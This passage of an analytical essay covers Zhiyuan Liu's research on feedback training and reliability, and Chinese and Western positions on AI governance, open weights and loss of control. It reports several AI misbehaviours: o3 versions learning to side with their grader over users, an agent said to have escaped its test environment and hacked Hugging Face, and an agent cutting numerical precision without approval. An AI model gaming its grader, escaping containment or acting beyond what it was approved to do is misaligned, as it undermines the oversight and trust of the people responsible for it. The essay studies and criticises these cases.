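Long before *H-Neurons*, the group tried to make models more reliable through feedback training, which adjusts a model based on judgements of its answers. Chen, Liu and Sun describe the standard version, in which people rate answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

*UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset and paper Liu co-authored, replaced the human judges with GPT-4, which scored answers from many models on instruction-following, truthfulness (whether the answer is correct), honesty (whether its confidence is justified) and helpfulness. Harmlessness is not a criterion, so a model trained on these scores alone gets no direct credit for refusing a dangerous request and may lose points for not following instructions. The group did consider harm elsewhere. ModelBest hosted a seminar on the safety and ethics of large models in September 2023, and the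 speaker's reading list, *llm safety and ethics* (2023), includes a survey of bias and a benchmark of safety questions.

The team used the scores to train a reward model, a network that predicts how a judge would rate an answer. Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of several answers or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. When trained on UltraFeedback alone, the team's reward model agreed with human preferences in about 67% of comparisons, over 6 points better than other open reward models. Perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal because people also disagree with one another on such comparisons, but the score a model learns to raise is still only a rough measure of what people want.

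A single score for a long answer also gives little information about which part was wrong. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in models that describe images and often mention objects that aren't there. Yao is ModelBest's Yao Yuan, and Liu was one of four senior researchers who advised on the project's design. Annotators rewrote only the false segments of each description, and the training method gave the corrected words more weight than the unchanged ones. With about 1,400 corrected samples, the team reduced the base model's hallucination rate by 34.8%. Yu and colleagues treat a trustworthy model as essentially one that rarely hallucinates, and alignment as the training that makes it so.

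They planned to collect such corrections from AI models next, which would be cheaper than employing people. *Text2Grad* (2025), from another group, combines the two ideas. An AI annotator critiques each answer to UltraFeedback's questions and quotes the exact phrases that are good or poor, so that training can act on those phrases. For mathematics and programming, many developers now reward answers that a program can check, instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Liu's group has also worked on better measurement with RAGEval, listed on Liu's ACL Anthology page, which tests systems that look up documents before they answer and scores them for completeness, hallucination and irrelevance.

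The finding about base models suggests a limit to all this training. If instruction tuning leaves the H-Neurons almost unchanged, feedback may teach a model when to suppress a tendency without removing it. Hu and colleagues, citing work from Berkeley, raise the related concern that alignment generalises much less widely than pre-training, which leaves a lot of room for attacks.

### Whether reliable answers show safe aims

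Even if all of this worked, and a model answered truthfully, rejected false premises and refused to help with weapons, its developers still wouldn't know why it behaved well. It might have learned to serve people, or only to score well with its grader. Both kinds of model will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards good ones, so a capable agent of the second kind could pass every test in this section. The two may behave differently once the grader makes a mistake or nobody is grading.

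Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or to do what users or developers want. If researchers train a model to believe that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model starts writing in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. So the team trained models to believe that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another, and observed which preference the models followed. They did this through further training on synthetic documents instead of stating the beliefs in the prompt, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

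The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. The result comes from one run of one model, under beliefs that the researchers had planted, and siding with a grader falls far short of trying to escape human control. But it shows that training can strengthen the wrong aim while scores go up. It also complicates the H-Neurons account, because stopping a model from over-complying with users would not stop it from complying with its grader.

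The 2024 introduction is the closest Liu has come to a reply. In it, Hu and colleagues list unsolved problems of alignment, including reward misspecification, where the reward measures the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, where a model carries a wrong goal from training into new situations. They close by citing Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argues that a less intelligent species can hardly control a more intelligent one, and they call for an urgent answer. They also cite a proof that some prompt can always break an aligned model. Liu has therefore put his name to the view that current training does not guarantee safe aims, although the text has four other signatories and proposes no way to test what a model's aims are. He is not known to have addressed the objection since.

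The group's method might help with such a test, because a detector that reads activations does not have to trust the model's answers. Training one requires examples with reliable labels. Gao and colleagues could label every answer true or false because TriviaQA comes with an answer key. No such key exists for a model's aims, but experiments like Højmark and colleagues' could supply something close to one by producing cases in which a model demonstrably favored its grader over its users.

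## Governance, and how Liu compares with other Chinese and Western researchers

It matters a great deal who may build, release and run a capable model as long as nobody can reliably tell what goals it has. Liu has publicly and strongly supported open release. He is not known to have proposed any rule for developers, such as a licence, a compulsory safety test or a limit on what they may publish.

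### Open models and the United States

Liu made his fullest remarks on openness after a case of copying. On 29 May 2024 a Stanford University team announced Llama3-V, a model for images and text that supposedly cost less than 500 dollars to train. Internet users found that its code was a reformatted version of ModelBest's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, according to Global Times' *China runs to be one of top global players in AI* (2024), an interview with Liu. The two models also made the same mistakes, and the Stanford team apologised.

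Liu responded on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that AI advances quickly because people around the world share algorithms, data and models. He wrote that this sharing depends on obeying licences, trusting other contributors and respecting earlier work. ModelBest also relied on sharing when it built the copied model on Meta's Llama 3. Liu did not ask for tighter control of models in response to the copying.

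The case also shows how little a licence can do. The licence gave ModelBest a claim to credit, but the apology came only after public embarrassment. Liu's principles suit honest colleagues, but safety rules exist mainly for people who would misuse a model, such as fraudsters and hackers, who have no academic reputation to lose and usually work in secret.

Liu told Global Times that Chinese and American developers of open models have a lot to learn from each other. He said China was still catching up, because several key technologies of the past decade came from the US, and urged Chinese researchers to become innovators instead of followers. His tone is much milder than that of the American investor Vinod Khosla, whom the newspaper quotes as saying that the US is in "an AI war with China".

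Liu's description of the gap is now out of date, at least for open models. By 2026 Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-model downloads worldwide, more than American ones, according to *开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster 央视网. But ModelBest's kernel-writing system still ran on Anthropic's Claude that year.

The same broadcast shows why praising openness carries no political risk in China. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping put open and shared development first among his proposals for governing AI. ModelBest also gains users by giving models away. Liu may still be sincere, but these two facts make his support for open source weaker evidence of a considered view on safety.

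### The public warnings and their signatories

Liu talks about countries cooperating to build AI, while several of his colleagues at Tsinghua have signed statements calling for countries to cooperate in restraining it.

The best-known statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zhang Yaqin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as signatories when the statement was launched. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it.

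The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists draft joint declarations. Bengio, Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reports that participants called for coordinated global action against uncontrolled frontier development. All four conveners also signed the fifth declaration, in London in 2026. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, a separate initiative, called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses human intelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. Yao and Zhang Yaqin also signed that statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

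TechNode does not name Liu, and neither does Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Both articles mention only a few prominent people, so they do not show whether he signed. Even if he did not, that would mean little, because the dialogues are small meetings and he may not have attended.

Publicly expressed opinions in China are also generally hard to interpret. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three leading researchers, points out that experts usually avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines but can speak fairly freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. Extinction risk seems to be one of those subjects, since Yao and Zhang Yaqin have repeatedly signed statements about it while holding senior posts at Liu's university. Liu could therefore probably speak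 about it too, but researchers stay silent on most subjects for ordinary reasons such as lack of time or interest.

### How smaller models escape the rules

Liu's technical work bears on governance more than his remarks do. Several laws identify powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. Legislators like this measure because developers can calculate it in advance, whereas experts disagree about how to test whether a model is dangerous.

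Training a standard language model takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about $7 \times 10^{23}$, which is fourteen times below the EU's line. If the densing law holds, models of that size will keep gaining abilities that once required far larger ones.

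If a model took $10^{26}$ operations to train, and the number of parameters needed to match it halves every 3.5 months, then successors trained on the same amount of text will need fewer than $10^{25}$ operations in slightly under a year. In practice the fall is slower, because developers often compensate for a smaller model by training it on more text, and halving the parameters while doubling the text leaves training compute unchanged. The densing law therefore directly undermines rules based on model size, but it undermines rules based on training compute only to the extent that developers don't offset smaller models with extra training.

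In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of the broader trend towards cheaper training. More people can afford to train a model of a given standard (the access effect), but everyone, including the richest laboratories, also gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

If a laboratory has a thousand times as much compute as a small company, and the compute required for any given ability falls tenfold a year, the company will reach the laboratory's present level in three years. By then the laboratory will have improved too, so efficiency alone need not let small developers overtake large ones. This is reassuring if the worry is who leads, but much less so if it is a particular dangerous skill, because a model that can plan a serious cyberattack is still dangerous when a better one exists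 elsewhere.

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large developers, who usually discover new capabilities first, should test for emerging risks and share what they find, and that governments should prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If the densing law applied to dangerous skills, governments would have about 28 months, the time an ability takes to move from a trillion-parameter model to a phone, and probably longer for skills that depend on many obscure facts.

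Open release can greatly shorten the delay. 央视网 reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone could download the model immediately, and the main remaining obstacle was the cost of the hardware to run it. The kind of progress Liu's group measures removes that obstacle too.

As the size of a single training run becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do, regulators might do better to look at how much computing power a company has for all its research. Even a laboratory that trains its final model cheaply needs computing power for the experiments leading up to it.

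### Rules based on what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to regulate capability itself. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the senior author of one such proposal, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that capability and safety should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other, and that capability is currently far ahead. "Red lines" on the graph mark potentially irreversible catastrophes, and "yellow lines" give early warning. A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while one above it would have to meet stricter safety requirements.

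The 45-degree image is more of a slogan than a law, because safety and capability have no common unit and the angle depends on how someone draws the axes. Yang and colleagues themselves allow some deviation. The yellow line is more useful because it would apply equally to small and large models, provided somebody can measure the dangerous ability.

Dayiheng Liu (not to be confused with Zhiyuan Liu), who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, doubts that anyone can do so reliably. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, he called grading models by capability a flawed approach. Today's tests may underestimate a model because better methods of further training may unlock new abilities years after its release. 中国青年报's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026), a newspaper report on the debate, says he would look to laws and industry standards instead.

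His premise is convincing, but it doesn't favour open release. If a published model may be more dangerous than its tests showed, developers need a wider safety margin before they publish it. He also listed two risks specific to open models. Developers can't withdraw or repair every copy once people have downloaded the model, and anyone with the weights can remove the built-in safeguards. A company that serves its model from its own computers can at least correct a mistake quickly.

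Others in China do favour grading. In July 2026 玉渊谭天, a state-media commentary account, proposed leaving basic abilities open, restricting some frontier ones, and requiring safety tests and access controls for high-risk ones. Its article *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026) accuses Western critics of using safety to attack open models, but even it does not support releasing everything. In Wuzhen, DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi said the company, one of China's leading developers of open models, is studying how to limit certain abilities in its models (光明网, *人工智能乌镇对话*, 2026).

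### What people gain from open and local models

"Open" and "on-device" mean different things, although ModelBest's models are often both. A company can put a closed model on a phone and update it like any other app, but it can't watch for misuse while the phone is offline. A company that publishes a model's weights can monitor the copy it runs in its own data centre, but no others. If an open model runs on a private device, the company can neither fix it remotely nor monitor it.

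The lack of a supervisor also makes such a model private. A hospital can analyse patient records without sending them to a supplier, and a user in a repressive country can ask a question without a company logging it. Local models also work without a network. Dayiheng Liu pointed out in Wuzhen that outsiders adapt open models for minority languages and specialised uses that large companies neglect, and that academics with little computing power can take part in research they could not have started from scratch.

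Open weights can also help defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. According to 玉渊谭天, the platform's security team first tried to analyse more than ten thousand attack records with commercial models, but kept running into obstacles. The team then installed the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours. Attackers can install GLM-5.2 too, but the case shows that closed models' filters may obstruct a defender during an emergency.

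The argument about power is less clear-cut. Liu co-wrote a 2024 article that listed the distribution of social power as one of the challenges of large models. Open models reduce people's dependence on a few suppliers, but the performance effect keeps the largest investors ahead, and ModelBest's founders expect superintelligence to form a separate tier above the models on everyone's devices. Widely available models would stop a few firms from controlling ordinary AI, but would do much less to limit whoever controls the strongest system.

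### When general intelligence might arrive

Zhang Yaqin, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, has given the clearest timetable among Chinese researchers. In his June 2024 essay *人工智能发展的一些观点*, he forecast general intelligence within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He expected AI to master language, images and sound within five years, the physical world within ten, and intelligence linked to living bodies within twenty. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has given dates around 2045, according to Logogram.

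The Western warnings of late 2026 sound far more urgent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected.

Zhang and Huang made their forecasts by 2024, and much has happened since, so this contrast should not be read as Chinese patience and Western alarm. Even then, nationality did not predict opinion. At a Beijing panel in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, the Academy's founding chairman, defended the idea that larger models and more data would keep producing progress. Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* When the moderator cited the French researcher Yann LeCun's view that training on text alone cannot reach human-level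 intelligence, Zhang replied that people who expect this route to run out soon are not real practitioners.

Liu is more cautious than Huang about robots. In June 2026, Huang told 智东西 that robots might match people at everyday physical work in two or three years. A month later, Liu said that AI for robots had not even had its "ChatGPT moment".

### Whether people could lose control

Zeng Yi gives the starkest Chinese answer. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, he said that there has always been a risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct, and that nobody has found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He concluded that no AI can be completely safe, so people should never let it make decisions for them (观察者网, *“AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在”*, 2026).

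The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Human decision-makers aren't completely safe either, and few people would insist on approving every step of a program that speeds up matrix multiplication. But Zeng identifies a gap in Liu's idea that human agency should remain the outermost driving force. Under Liu's formula, AI could make every decision below the level of overall purpose, while Zeng would let it make none. Most practical questions about oversight fall between these positions, such as which decisions an AI may make alone and which a person must be able to reverse.

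Zhang Hongjiang is most worried about models whose designers meant no harm. In September 2026 he told 第一财经 (*专访张宏江*, 2026) that AI had probably crossed some of the red lines he and others drew in Beijing in 2024. Those lines forbid AI to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive people. He was alarmed less by the damage from the Hugging Face attack than by the fact that the agent had not been built to attack anyone. The halved numerical precision in ModelBest's ForgeTrain experiments is a much milder case of the same problem, an agent pursuing a legitimate goal in a way nobody had approved.

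Huang agrees that people cannot fully control AI, but is calmer about it. In 经济观察报's *智源黄铁军* (2026), he said that AI is rather like a black box, and that people can neither control it nor guarantee that it will benefit only them. He compares people and AI to parents and children, and hopes for rational coexistence. He told 智东西 that people should not exaggerate the danger, and that developers can monitor a robot's perceptions and intentions completely. The claim about monitoring is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as a black box. He may mean that engineers can restrain a particular robot even if humanity can't control AI in general, but researchers have not learned to read a machine's intentions.

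The concerns of Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, are closer to those in Liu's own papers. Logogram quotes him as saying in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines, even though machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, and he stressed the harms of bias and fraud with faked images. Hinton and Christiano fear a different loss of control, in which a capable system resists correction. Liu co-signed a 2024 text that mentions this danger, but his research deals mainly with the unreliability Zhang described.

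### What they want done

The table groups people and companies by what they support, using both recent statements and earlier signatures.

| Position | In China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk deserves global priority (2023) | Zeng Yi, Zhang Yaqin | Hinton, Bengio, Amodei |
| A six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4 (2023) | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun | Bengio |
| Red lines that AI must not cross (2024) | Zhang Hongjiang, Andrew Yao | Hinton, Bengio |
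| No superintelligence until it is safe (2025) | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin | Hinton, Bengio |
| Open weights carry special risks | Zhang Hongjiang, Dayiheng Liu | Hinton, Amodei |
| Open models deserve support | Zhiyuan Liu, Gao Xi, Xue Lan | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta |

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the source for Zeng's signature on the pause letter, and Logogram is the source for Huang's. Dayiheng Liu could appear in both of the last two rows, since he sees the risks but still publishes models. In 2024 Zhang Hongjiang emphasized that open models are easier to verify, and in 2026 that they are easier to misuse. Both are true, because access to the weights makes it easier to inspect a model and to misuse it.

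People who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy, even within the West. In October 2026 Bengio urged researchers who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, wants to slow it down from within. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In China, Huang signed the pause letter but later argued that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. According to Logogram, his institute has not been a major producer of safety research, unlike Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai.

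In his 2024 essay, Zhang Yaqin made two proposals that would apply directly to a company like ModelBest. He asked companies, foundations and research institutes to devote at least 10% of their spending on large models to studying the risks, and he wanted every robot or software agent to have a person or company legally responsible for it. The second proposal suits cars and factory robots, which have owners and serial numbers, but it would be much harder to apply to a modified copy of an open model on an unidentified person's laptop.

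Signatories of the 2026 London declaration warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to treat this as a common threat and to protect critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University. Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua technology policy specialist, had made a similar appeal on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026 alongside two Western researchers, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads.

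Zhang Hongjiang would go furthest in setting aside national rivalry. He told 第一财经 that national interests should give way when human survival is at stake, and that countries need shared oversight because no state or company can be expected to hold back alone. He said this is harder than nuclear arms control because satellites and seismographs can detect nuclear sites and tests, whereas AI models are software made by many competing companies.

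Smaller models make the difficulty worse because they can run on phones, and inspectors could never search every phone. But developers still train small models in data centres, where inspectors can find the hardware and question the people who run it. An agreement of the kind Zhang wants would have to rely mainly on inspecting data centres before developers publish the weights.
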